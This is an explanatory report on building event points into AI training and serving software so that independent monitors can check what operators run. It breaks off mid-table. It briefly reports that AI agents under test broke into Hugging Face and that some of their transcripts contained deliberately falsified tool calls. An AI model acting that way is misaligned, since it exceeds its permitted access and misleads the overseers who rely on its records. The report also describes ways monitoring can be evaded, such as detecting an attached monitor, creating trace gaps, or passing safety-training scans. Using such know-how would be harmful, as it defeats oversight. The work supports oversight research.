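# Built-in instrumentation hooks for independent monitoring of AI training and inference

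## What built-in event points are and what an independent monitor needs

An event point is a fixed place in a program's code where the program can report an event to an attached monitor. Operating systems, databases and language runtimes have had event points for about two decades, mainly so that engineers can find out why a busy machine is slow. The software that trains and runs AI models could have them too. A training framework could report every checkpoint it writes, and a serving engine, which runs a trained model for many users at once, could report every request it admits. An independent monitor is a person or program that receives these events and does not answer to the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system. Such a monitor might then have evidence other than the operator's own account.

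Nobody has yet built a training framework or serving engine for independent oversight in this way. Most of the evidence comes from the neighbouring fields of performance tracing, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside models) and operating system security.

An outside evaluator who has only a lab's own logs cannot verify that the lab's serving engine ran its safety classifier, a smaller model that screens for harmful content, on every request in a given month. Suppose the logs list 990,000 requests, each with a classifier result. The engine may have served exactly 990,000 requests, or it may have served a million, with 10,000 taking a path that neither called the classifier nor wrote a log line. The logs would be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a count of requests from a source other than the lab's logging code.

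Outside researchers faced a version of this problem in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access that three researchers had over six days on OpenAI's premises. They could not query OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and relied on datasets that OpenAI supplied at their request. The initial set held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 after the researchers pointed out gaps. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small tests. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that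 the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. This was a sensible check, but both datasets it compared came from OpenAI.

The researchers had to reconstruct events from whatever records the software happened to keep. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming throughout, so the gaps had little to do with ill will. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants for such work: running the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and classifiers run over the training data. This access helps investigators reconstruct events afterwards, while event points would record them as the system runs.

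### Event points, hooks and monitors

When a program reaches an event point that a monitor has attached to, it runs a function called a hook. The hook may count the event, copy some of the program's data, or send the count and the data to the monitor. If no monitor has attached, the program continues.

In static instrumentation, developers write named event points into the source code, each with a set of arguments. *Instrumenting CPython with DTrace and SystemTap*, by Malcolm and Langa, lists the ones in CPython, the standard implementation of Python. They fire when a function begins or returns, when a line is about to execute, when the interpreter reclaims memory or imports a module, and when code calls Python's audit function. Whoever compiles the interpreter has to switch them on with a build option, and Malcolm and Langa warn that a tracing script written for one version of CPython may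 stop working, or work incorrectly, on another. Both conditions matter more to an outside monitor than to engineers tracing their own software, because the operator usually compiles the interpreter.

In dynamic instrumentation, a tracer attaches to a program at places its developers did not mark, typically by patching the machine code at the start of a function. This gives a monitor far more places to watch than static event points do. However, any release can rename a function or change its arguments, and the monitor must work out from the code what it means for execution to reach that place. A documented static event point saves an outsider that work, but it lets the developers decide what is visible.

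Much of this technique comes from performance tracing. *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* (Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal, 2004) presented DTrace, a facility for Sun Microsystems' Solaris operating system that could attach to many tens of thousands of points in the kernel (the core of the operating system) and in ordinary programs. It had no effect on the system when nothing was enabled. Cantrill and colleagues report that engineers used it to find serious performance problems on live systems that existing tools had missed. User-level statically defined tracing (USDT), now the usual way to compile event points into ordinary programs on Unix-like systems, also came from DTrace. Linux developers later added tracepoints, which are static event points in the Linux kernel's source. Linux Security Modules, part of the kernel since version 2.6, comes from operating system security.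 When the kernel is about to open a file or start a program, it calls a security module, which can block the action, whereas a tracepoint can only report it.

### One training step and one request

Training a model means repeating one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The framework loads a batch of data, and an event here could record the batch's identifier and source files. In the forward pass, the model turns the batch into predictions, layer by layer, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. Each tensor operation, such as a matrix multiplication, can produce an event when it starts and another when it ends. A hook after a layer can copy the activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output.

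The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight in the model how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Its tensor operations produce start and end events as well. In a large run, N GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic) typically work on different shares of the batch, so they exchange gradients and take the mean:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

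An event here could include the number of GPUs taking part and the volume of data they exchanged. Next the optimiser updates the weights, in the simplest case by w ← w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The event for this update could include the step number and η. At intervals the framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights on disk, and could report the file's name, size and cryptographic hash.

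When a user's request reaches the inference engine, the engine queues it, and an event records its identifier, arrival time and length. A scheduler then groups it with other users' requests into a batch, and another event lists the requests in that batch. In prefill, the model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for reuse. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 500-token reply ordinarily takes about 500 decode steps. Prefill and each decode step can produce events, and a final event can record why generation stopped.

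The safety classifier often runs as a separate program, before the queue or after decode, so it does not appear in that sequence. Answering the evaluator's question then requires event points in both programs and a shared request identifier. Every identifier the engine admits must also appear in the classifier's events.

Operators already keep part of this record, largely for billing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four report token counts for each request, with separate figures for cached tokens and internal reasoning. For models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks ("experts"), none of the four shows customers which experts handled a request. The software already produces that information on every run, so only a way to report it is missing.

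The work is also split between the host and the GPU. The framework's control code runs on the host, the ordinary processor and its memory, and hands the arithmetic to the GPU. The host usually continues without waiting for the result, so an event point in host code tends to mark when the host submitted the work, not when the GPU finished it. Activations normally stay in GPU memory until some code copies them out. Engines can also record a sequence of GPU work as a CUDA graph and replay it as one unit, without returning to the host program between operations. An event point between two tensor operations in the host code fires when the engine records the graph but not when the GPU replays it. Serving engines use CUDA graphs especially in decode, where each step is so short that submitting the work can take a large share of the time.

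### Who is watching

Today's tracing tools serve the operator's own engineers, who can add an event point, read everything it reports and remove it the same day. Outsiders learn what the engineers found from the operator's statements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views gathered at three workshops of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where one participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

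A hosted monitor is an outside party's program or staff working inside the operator's infrastructure. It may have no obligations to the operator and still depend on it for all its evidence. Whoever administers the machine can detach the monitor, send some requests to a different machine, or install a build whose event points report something else. The Hugging Face investigators had less access than a hosted monitor, since they worked from exported data. The operator had also brought them in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes engaging the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and working with METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour.

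Besides on-site access, a monitor that the operator does not control needs a way to establish which software is running, such as attestation (a signed statement rooted in the machine's hardware). It also needs to receive events through a channel where the operator cannot edit them unnoticed.

The difference matters a good deal in the four levels of audit that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors can switch safety classifiers on and off through the model's programming interface but take the company's statements largely at face value. They could learn that a classifier works without learning whether it ran on every request. The third level adds continuous monitoring over several years, but auditors still assume that the monitoring works as intended, which is roughly the position of a hosted monitor that the company treats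 well. Only the fourth level, with tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation, is meant to work even if the company deceives its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither of the top two levels feasible yet, but thought the third could become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Ansari reaches a similar position from the technical side, by separating monitoring (evidence of what a system does) from verification (assurance that the evidence is true) and enforcement (intervening in the system's behaviour). In the evaluator's case, the classifier is enforcement and the record that it ran is monitoring, but the evaluator lacks verification. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates rely on technology already in commercial use, but that readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates. The ratings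 are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

### Anderson's requirements

Computer security had a standard for monitors that face a hostile party long before these tools existed. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He was concerned about malicious users with legitimate access who write programs to reach data they have no right to see. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do.

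He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof. It must always be invoked, and any program that runs without the check counts as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many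 to verify. CUDA graphs create a similar problem for a monitor. While the GPU replays a graph, event points in the host code between the graph's operations do not run, so the monitor must either trust the graph or find another way to check it.

These requirements concern access control, which differs from observation. A reference monitor can refuse an action before it happens, while an observer only receives a report and may not notice if the report never arrives. The requirement that the mechanism always be invoked carries over almost unchanged as complete mediation, meaning that no relevant action can occur without passing an event point. Tamper-proofing has to cover more, because someone could drop or alter an event on its way to the monitor. The size limit can reasonably apply to the event points and the delivery path alone, though that leaves open whether the large program around them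 calls the event points correctly.

Anderson took physical security, working hardware and reliable identification of users as given, which made sense when the computer's owner wanted it secure. An independent monitor cannot make the same assumptions, because it is watching the owner, who controls all three. Where the manufacturer maintains the software, Anderson wrote, nobody can certify that it is free of trap doors. Monitors face a similar problem, since AI operators commonly maintain their own serving software. He also thought that a system not originally designed for security had little chance of acquiring it by retrofit, which is some reason to prefer built-in event points over tracers attached later.

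Two practical requirements belong beside Anderson's. One is low overhead, since an operator has good reason to refuse monitoring that slows its service. *DTrace* (2005), a slide presentation of the tool, says that tracing should have no effect when it is off and that accidental misuse should never bring the system down. Those priorities suit performance engineers, who turn tracing on for an hour to find a fault. But a monitor that must see every request is always on, so oversight needs low overhead while tracing is running.

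The other is limited disclosure. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe worried that monitoring could itself invade users' privacy. Companies also have secrets to protect. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR to publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of its models' reasoning. How much a monitor has to see depends on the question. To learn whether a classifier ran, the evaluator needs request identifiers, times, the classifier's version and confirmation that it returned a result, but not the text of any prompt. A monitor that reads activations to judge what a model is doing needs data from which someone might reconstruct part of the user's prompt.

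## What a monitor can learn from internal events

A monitor can answer some questions by counting events, such as whether the safety classifier ran on every request, provided that no events are missing or false. Activations can help with questions that need interpretation, such as whether a user was attempting an attack or whether someone has removed a model's safety training. For training runs, a monitor can learn a good deal from records of framework calls and weight updates.

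### Scoring a request

To build an activation probe, developers start with labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run each example through the model and copy the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. For each token these form a vector h of several thousand numbers. Training then finds a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w·h + b

tends to be high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A request has many tokens, so the activation probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule is to take the mean. The monitor flags the request if the result exceeds a threshold.

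*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test examples came from six existing datasets, including medical transcriptions and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, meaning a random high-stakes example outscored a random low-stakes one more than nine times in ten.

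That figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because serious cases are rare in ordinary traffic and false alarms outnumber them. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes examples raised a flag, the best activation probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model that read the text caught 55%. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. Out of a million conversations, the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and 9,990 others, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

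Activation probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a mid-sized language model doing the same job. The estimate leaves out the work of obtaining the activations, which a serving engine has to copy out before an outside monitor can use them. A probe can therefore screen everything and pass uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests this combination beat either method alone, except when it used the strongest language model. It then came close to that model's performance with much less computation.

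### When the inputs change

Google DeepMind has used activation probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. They tested many designs on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The figures below show the percentage of attacks missed by a simple activation probe that takes the mean, by the design they selected for further work, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to judge the text.

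| Input | Mean of token scores | Selected design | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Conversations that turn malicious gradually | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Averaging scores across the whole prompt causes the failure on long prompts. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt the mean is +2, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is almost exactly −1. The selected design takes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower the result.

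Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, since a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. A simpler design that kept the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The selected design flagged 1.23% and 11.48% of these, respectively. Kramár and colleagues could also fix the problem by training on long prompts, but this raised the training cost 22-fold.

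No design detected disguised attacks well. The selected design missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and according to the paper, its techniques do little against attackers who adapt. A monitor could reasonably use such scores to choose which conversations to examine, but not to certify that a service had helped with no attacks.

Combining methods helped here too. When the activation probe passed only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

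An independent monitor may need a different threshold from the developer's. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. That makes sense for a company that does not want to block its customers, but a regulator might weigh the errors differently. The monitor can choose its own threshold if the event point reports the score, but not if it reports only yes or no. The monitor also needs access to each new model, because the weights w work for only one layer of one model.

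### Whether activations add anything to the text

A model's activations are computed from its weights and the text so far, so an activation probe that screens requests has no information about the user that a reader of the prompt lacks. It may only recover what the text already shows. Some probe mistakes look like simple word association. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also wrongly rate prompts that called for "responsible" money laundering as low-stakes.

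A second monitor that takes little compute can be useful even if it has no new information. In the tests on Gemini, the selected activation probe did better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks but worse on gradual conversations and disguised attacks. Because the two make different mistakes, using both can improve monitoring. This is a good reason to use activation probes, but it does not show that activations contain information missing from the text. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals.

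The case for monitoring internal events seems stronger when the question is about the model itself, because a model could write text that hides what it is doing. The evidence is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who detected deception across varied datasets with linear activation probes, and Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that earlier probes for truthfulness failed simple tests of generalisation. Developers are already packaging activation probes for serving engines. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes one that estimates, before an agent acts, whether its next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output.

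Even an accurate score would not prove intent, because it measures resemblance to labelled examples. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes work, so the activation probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels. A security researcher and a criminal can also type the same request. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble defensive ones.

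Changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes is a better test of claims about the model than correlation. Researchers have done this for refusal. They found a direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. When they removed that direction from the weights, the model largely stopped refusing. This shows that the direction plays a part in refusal, which accuracy figures alone cannot establish.

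### Detecting altered safety training

People now use this technique, known as abliteration, to make uncensored versions of open models. A monitor therefore has reason to check whether the model an operator serves still has the safety training that evaluators tested. A hash of the weights can confirm an exact match, but legitimate compression or a change of file format also changes the hash. Testing the model's behaviour takes longer, and someone could train the model to refuse the test prompts but comply with others.

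Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to answer the question from activations. His tool runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It subtracts the mean activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones, which gives a direction, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

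separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and s is their pooled standard deviation. A value above 3.5 counts as intact safety training, and a value below 2 counts as no safety training. The scan covers three such sets of prompts and takes 10 to 40 seconds per model.

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. He classified each one using thresholds set on the other 13 and got 10 right (71%). Seven of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so answering "intact" every time would have scored 50%. Models with greater separation tended to comply less with 20 harmful prompts (r = −0.546, p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was not significant. The measurements were also noisy, with a median 95% confidence interval about 3.4 standard deviations wide, more than twice the gap between the two thresholds.

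Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is labeled as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but its separation was only 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the harmful prompts, so the scan was more accurate than the label. An abliterated version of Gemma passed the separation test but failed a second test, which compared its direction with the original model's. DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama, passed both tests regardless of the layer chosen, yet complied with 97% of the harmful prompts. A failed scan is a good reason to investigate, but a pass gives little assurance, especially if the operator knows about the scan and can choose a method to evade it.

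### Errors inside a training run

During training, engineers mostly watch the loss and the accuracy, which *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) calls coarse and noisy signals. Both can look healthy while the run is broken. In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. For certain layers, a bug in the optimiser limited the size of gradients on only one GPU, so copies of those layers that should have stayed identical drifted apart. The bug did not show in the loss. The developers noticed it after ten days, while investigating another error.

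*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool from software reliability research that catches such errors by checking invariants, rules that should hold throughout a run. One invariant for BLOOM would be that every GPU holds the same copy of any layer not split across GPUs.

TrainCheck learns its rules from a healthy run, usually of a library's official example. It uses dynamic instrumentation, wrapping the framework's functions as the program starts to record each call's start, end, arguments and result. It also records changes to the model and the optimiser, storing hashes of tensors instead of their values. From these records it generates candidate rules in a few standard forms: two values stay equal, one event happens inside another, calls occur in a set order, or a function's arguments and outputs meet certain constraints. It then works out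 the conditions under which each rule holds. Because most layers are split between GPUs, the BLOOM rule failed in 38 comparisons for every one in which it held. A method that kept only the most common patterns would have discarded it.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors. TrainCheck caught 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Detectors that tracked loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two. In the BLOOM case, the bug took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

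The two errors that TrainCheck missed are relevant to oversight because an independent monitor would want to know how long a run lasted and what the operator saved. In one, the software miscalculated the number of training steps and stopped early. In the other, the function that saves checkpoints wrote some weights incorrectly. TrainCheck cannot follow ordinary Python numbers without a prohibitive slowdown, and it does not examine variables inside a function. Developers could build event points into the framework that report the step count and the checkpoint's hash directly, so these misses are an argument for static instrumentation.

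To decide what counted as a detection, Jiang and colleagues also ran a repaired version of each program and checked whether it set off the same alarm. The score of 18 out of 20 therefore measures how many faults TrainCheck catches, not how often it raises an alarm on a healthy run. TrainCheck limits false alarms by discarding any rule whose conditions it cannot work out and checking the others only where their conditions apply. Before treating an alarm as a sign of wrongdoing, a monitor would still need to know the false alarm rate on the operator's own code, which may differ a lot from a library's examples.

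All 20 errors were also faults that the developers would have wanted to find, and none involved an operator hiding something. Rules of the same form would still work well for oversight. For example, "each request must contain a classifier call" has the same form as TrainCheck's rule that each optimiser step must contain a change to the weights. For oversight, someone would write the rules from what the operator had promised, because rules inferred from a run that already broke the promise would be wrong. Hashes also suit a monitor with limited access, because they show whether two sets of weights match without revealing either.

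The table sets out six kinds of event that a framework or serving engine could report.

| Event | Question it helps to answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request admitted, and classifier result returned, with a shared identifier | Did the classifier run on every request? | Follows from counting if the events are complete and genuine; untested for independent oversight |
| Activation probe score for a request | Does the request resemble known misuse? | Good on familiar inputs, poor on disguised attacks (Kramár and colleagues) |
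| Activations for fixed test prompts when a model loads | Has someone removed the safety training? | Weak: 14 models, and one kind of change escapes detection (Messenger) |
| Hash of the weights after each update | Do the GPUs hold matching copies, and did the update change anything? | Good for accidental errors (Jiang and colleagues); untested against concealment |
| Start and end of each framework call | Did each training step carry out the required operations in order? | Good for accidental errors (Jiang and colleagues); untested against concealment |
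| Checkpoint written, with its hash and step number | Does the model in service come from this training run? | Untested; compression or a new file format changes the hash |

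## How a static event point works and what it costs

An event point compiled into a program with USDT adds almost no overhead until a monitor attaches. After that, each event takes a fraction of a microsecond or more, so the total overhead depends mostly on how many events the monitor needs.

### From the source code to the monitor

Suppose the developers of a serving engine wrote it in C++. They add one line, a macro, at the place where the engine admits a request:

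```
DTRACE_PROBE2("engine", "request_admitted", request_id, length);
```

The first string names the provider, which lets a tracer distinguish the program's own event points from those in its libraries. The second names the event point, and up to twelve arguments can follow. According to eBPF Docs' *USDT (User Statically-Defined Tracing)*, the compiler turns this line into instructions that prepare the arguments, followed by a NOP, a processor instruction that does nothing. It also adds a note to the program file with the event point's name, the position of the NOP and where each argument will be.

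Anyone who has the file can list these notes with a standard command. Polar Signals' *USDT Probes* (2025), a blog post from a company that makes profiling software, shows the ones in CPython. The event point for the start of memory reclamation has one argument, recorded as `-4@-228(%rbp)`, which means a signed four-byte integer stored 228 bytes below the address in the processor register rbp. An outside monitor can therefore learn which event points a program declares without seeing its source code. But the notes do not record what an argument means or whether every request passes the event point.

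To attach, a tracer reads the note, calculates the NOP's memory address and registers it with the kernel. The kernel overwrites the NOP with a breakpoint, the instruction that debuggers use to stop a program. The tracer also supplies the hook, which on Linux is usually an eBPF program. eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel when an event occurs, after the kernel has verified that they are safe.

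When the engine reaches the breakpoint, the processor switches from the engine's code to the kernel. The kernel looks up the address and runs the eBPF program, which can read the registers and the engine's memory. Compilers put arguments in different places, so libbpf, the library that most such tools use, stores the locations from the note in a table for the eBPF program to read. In this example, the program would read the request's identifier and length, then add to a count or write both values to a buffer for the monitor. The kernel then carries out the instruction that the breakpoint replaced, which for a NOP means doing nothing, and returns to the engine. The thread that reached the event point waits until the kernel returns.

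A tracer can attach to a single process or to every process that runs the same file. Attaching to every process is safer for counting requests, because a monitor attached to one process would miss a second copy of the engine. According to Polar Signals, older kernels do not support attaching to every process at once for shared libraries, so the tracer has to attach to each one separately.

Python code needs a different method because it isn't compiled to machine code in advance. This matters for AI systems, since much of the code that controls training and serving is in Python. eBPF Docs describes libraries such as libstapsdt, which build a small shared library while the program runs and put the event points in it. The Python code then calls functions in that library. A monitor can't find these event points by inspecting the program file beforehand, so it has to search the libraries that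 the running process has loaded.

As with CPython, whoever builds a program or library can leave out its event points. Polar Signals reports that the Linux distributions Fedora and Ubuntu include more than 80 event points in the standard C library that Debian disables. Programs run the same way without them, so an outside monitor should check whether the version the operator uses includes them.

### The attachment counter

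The program prepares the arguments before it reaches the NOP, so this takes time even when no monitor has attached. Preparing a request identifier that the engine already has takes almost no time, but hashing a checkpoint can take much longer. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each produces a 140 GB checkpoint. At 2 GB per second, the program would need 70 seconds to hash it, and that work would be wasted if no monitor had attached.

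The attachment counter solves this problem. It is a number in the program's memory, which the technical documentation calls a semaphore. The kernel raises it when an eBPF program attaches to the event point and lowers it when one detaches. The program computes the hash only if the counter is above zero. Counters are optional, and the note gives the address of any that exists. Each CPython event point that Polar Signals lists has its own counter.

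A permanent monitor, however, keeps the counter above zero, so the program has to compute the argument every time it reaches the event point. It therefore makes sense for oversight events to carry values the program already has, and to reserve values that take more work to compute for rare events such as checkpoints. The program can also detect monitoring by reading the counter, which is a problem if its behaviour could depend on whether it is monitored.

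### Attaching without the developers' help

The kernel can place a breakpoint on nearly any instruction, so dynamic instrumentation uses the same mechanism without a macro or a note. The tracer has to cope with new releases and also locate the arguments itself, possibly in a file that no longer contains function names. Polar Signals also points out that compilers sometimes inline a function, copying its body into the code that calls it. If the compiler inlines only some calls, the tracer can attach to the remaining function and miss every inlined call. For a monitor that relies on counts, this is worse than a failure to attach, because the count looks normal.

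In *ProfInfer*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used dynamic instrumentation to study the performance of llama.cpp, an open-source engine that runs language models on ordinary hardware. Without changing or recompiling llama.cpp, they attached eBPF programs to the start and end of functions at three levels: the function that processes each new token, the one that runs a group of tensor operations on a chosen processor, and the one that runs a single tensor operation. They could read the operation's name and type, and the dimensions and memory addresses of its tensors, from the functions' arguments.

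They did have to read its source code to choose the functions, which they describe as non-trivial in such a large and complex project. Tensor operations on the CPU, the GPU and a specialised AI processor each went through a different function. A monitor attached only to the CPU function would record no individual operations when the operator moved the work to a GPU.

ProfInfer can also follow pointers from a function's arguments to other data in memory. In a model that sends each token to a few of many experts, ProfInfer read the identifiers of the experts chosen at each step. Ansari found that none of four large providers disclosed this information to customers.

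With full tracing on, decoding slowed by 4.0%. Turning off optional features, such as recording tensor dimensions and hardware counters, reduced this to 2.8%. A leaner version written in C, on a different board, slowed decoding by 1.7% to 2.2%. Prefill was unaffected. When Zou and colleagues traced only tokens and groups of operations, the slowdown was 0.1%. By comparison, they measured a slowdown of about 8% from the profiler built into ONNX Runtime, another inference engine.

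These results are encouraging, but they come from small ARM boards running small models. Zou and colleagues give 5 tokens per second as an example of a required decoding speed. At that speed, a step takes 200 ms, so a 4% overhead is 8 ms. Adding 8 ms to a 10 ms step on a server would nearly double the step time. The added time should be less than 8 ms because a server's processor would handle each event faster, but the percentages measured on the boards can't be applied directly to servers.

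ProfInfer limits the slowdown with a control program that measures decoding speed and disables some of the tracing when the speed falls below the requirement. This suits performance engineers, who would rather lose some data than slow the service. In oversight, it would leave gaps in the record whenever the machine was busy, and an operator could create a gap deliberately by adding load. A monitor could use a safer rule that stops tracing individual tensor operations first, keeps counting requests and tokens, and records when the change took place.

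### Replacing the breakpoint with a system call

Much of an event's overhead comes from the breakpoint itself. On x86-64, the design used in Intel and AMD server processors, entering the kernel through a breakpoint takes longer than entering it through a system call, the usual way for a program to make a request to the kernel. In November 2024, Olsa proposed in the patch series *uprobes* that USDT event points use a system call instead. In his first benchmark, throughput rose from 4.893 million to 8.249 million events per second, an increase of about 69%.

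Kernel developers merged a later version into their development tree in August 2025. *uprobes/x86* (Olsa, 2025) describes the method, which requires a five-byte NOP instead of the traditional one-byte NOP. The first event still goes through a breakpoint. The kernel then adds a short piece of code, called a trampoline, to the program's memory and overwrites the NOP with a call to it, which is also five bytes long. From then on, each event calls the trampoline, which makes the system call. The kernel identifies the event point from the return address of the trampoline call, runs the eBPF program and returns. The kernel also presents the registers as they were before the trampoline call, so the eBPF program finds the arguments in the locations recorded in the note.

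On an Intel machine, the merged version handled 7.038 million events per second, compared with 3.148 million with the breakpoint and a one-byte NOP. This cut the time per event from about 0.32 to 0.14 microseconds. An ordinary system call took 0.07 microseconds in the same test, so entering and leaving the kernel now takes about half of the time per event. Olsa saw a somewhat smaller gain on AMD.

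ARM processors are unlikely to benefit. Mark Rutland, a developer at Arm, said in reply to the first proposal that he expected the hardware to handle breakpoints and system calls at the same speed, and that the kernel could not reliably insert the necessary call on ARM. Some large AI servers, including those built around Nvidia's Grace processor, have ARM hosts, so a monitor should measure the overhead on the operator's own hardware.

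Linux 6.18 added the faster path (Molnar, *Performance events updates for v6.18*, 2025), but developers must recompile existing programs with the longer NOP to use it. On older kernels, the longer NOP can be slower. Olsa reports 1.121 million events per second for a five-byte NOP on a kernel without special support for it, about a third of the rate for a one-byte NOP. In February 2026, Olsa proposed a fix in the patch series *libbpf*. The macro would produce both NOPs, one after the other, and libbpf would attach to the longer one only if the kernel supported the new system call.

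### Why five bytes became ten

The five-byte version could report false data. A function keeps its working data in a region of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the end of the part in use. When a program executes a call, the processor stores the return address just below the stack pointer. On x86-64, code may keep temporary data in the 128 bytes below the stack pointer without moving the pointer, and compilers sometimes put an event's argument there. According to the description of a test written for the fix, *selftests/bpf*, the return address overwrote the argument before the eBPF program read it.

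In the serving engine, the monitor might have received a code address in place of a request's length. The error would have been accidental, and the event would still have arrived on time with the right name. The call could also have destroyed temporary data that the engine still needed, and an operator has good reason to refuse a monitor that carries that risk.

The fix uses a ten-byte NOP, which leaves room for an extra instruction that moves the stack pointer down by 128 bytes before the call, so the return address lands beyond the temporary data. The speed stays about the same. The change entered the kernel's development tree in July 2026, and Olsa (2026), in *selftests/bpf*, adapted the existing tests to it. A monitor should confirm that the kernel has this fix, since a version number of 6.18 or later does not guarantee it. Programs compiled with the five-byte NOP still work on a corrected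 kernel, but they return to breakpoint speed until developers recompile them.

Rewriting the instructions safely was also difficult because other threads may be running them. In May 2026 the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra objected that a draft of the ten-byte version could let a thread execute a mixture of old and new bytes. Nakryiko (2026) replied on the kernel mailing list that the call to the trampoline would never need to change, because the trampoline stays at the same address for the life of the process. The version merged in July leaves the call's bytes in place when a monitor detaches, so a thread that has already reached the call can complete it.

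This history is a reason to test attaching and detaching the monitor on spare machines before doing either on a live service. It is also a reason to leave the monitor attached, since the kernel rewrites code only when the monitor attaches, when the first event occurs and when the monitor detaches.

### Calculating the overhead

If a step normally takes time T and produces n events that cost c each, the monitor adds this fraction to the step time:

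overhead = n·c / T

A model with 80 layers and a dozen tensor operations per layer produces roughly 1,000 events per decode step if each operation triggers one event. If the step takes 10 ms, the events take 1,000 × 0.32 = 320 microseconds with the breakpoint, or 3.2% of the step. With the system call, they take 140 microseconds, or 1.4%. The table also includes the slow case on older kernels and a hook assumed to take 2 microseconds.

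| How the event reaches the kernel | Cost per event | 10 events per step | 1,000 events per step |
|---|---|---|---|
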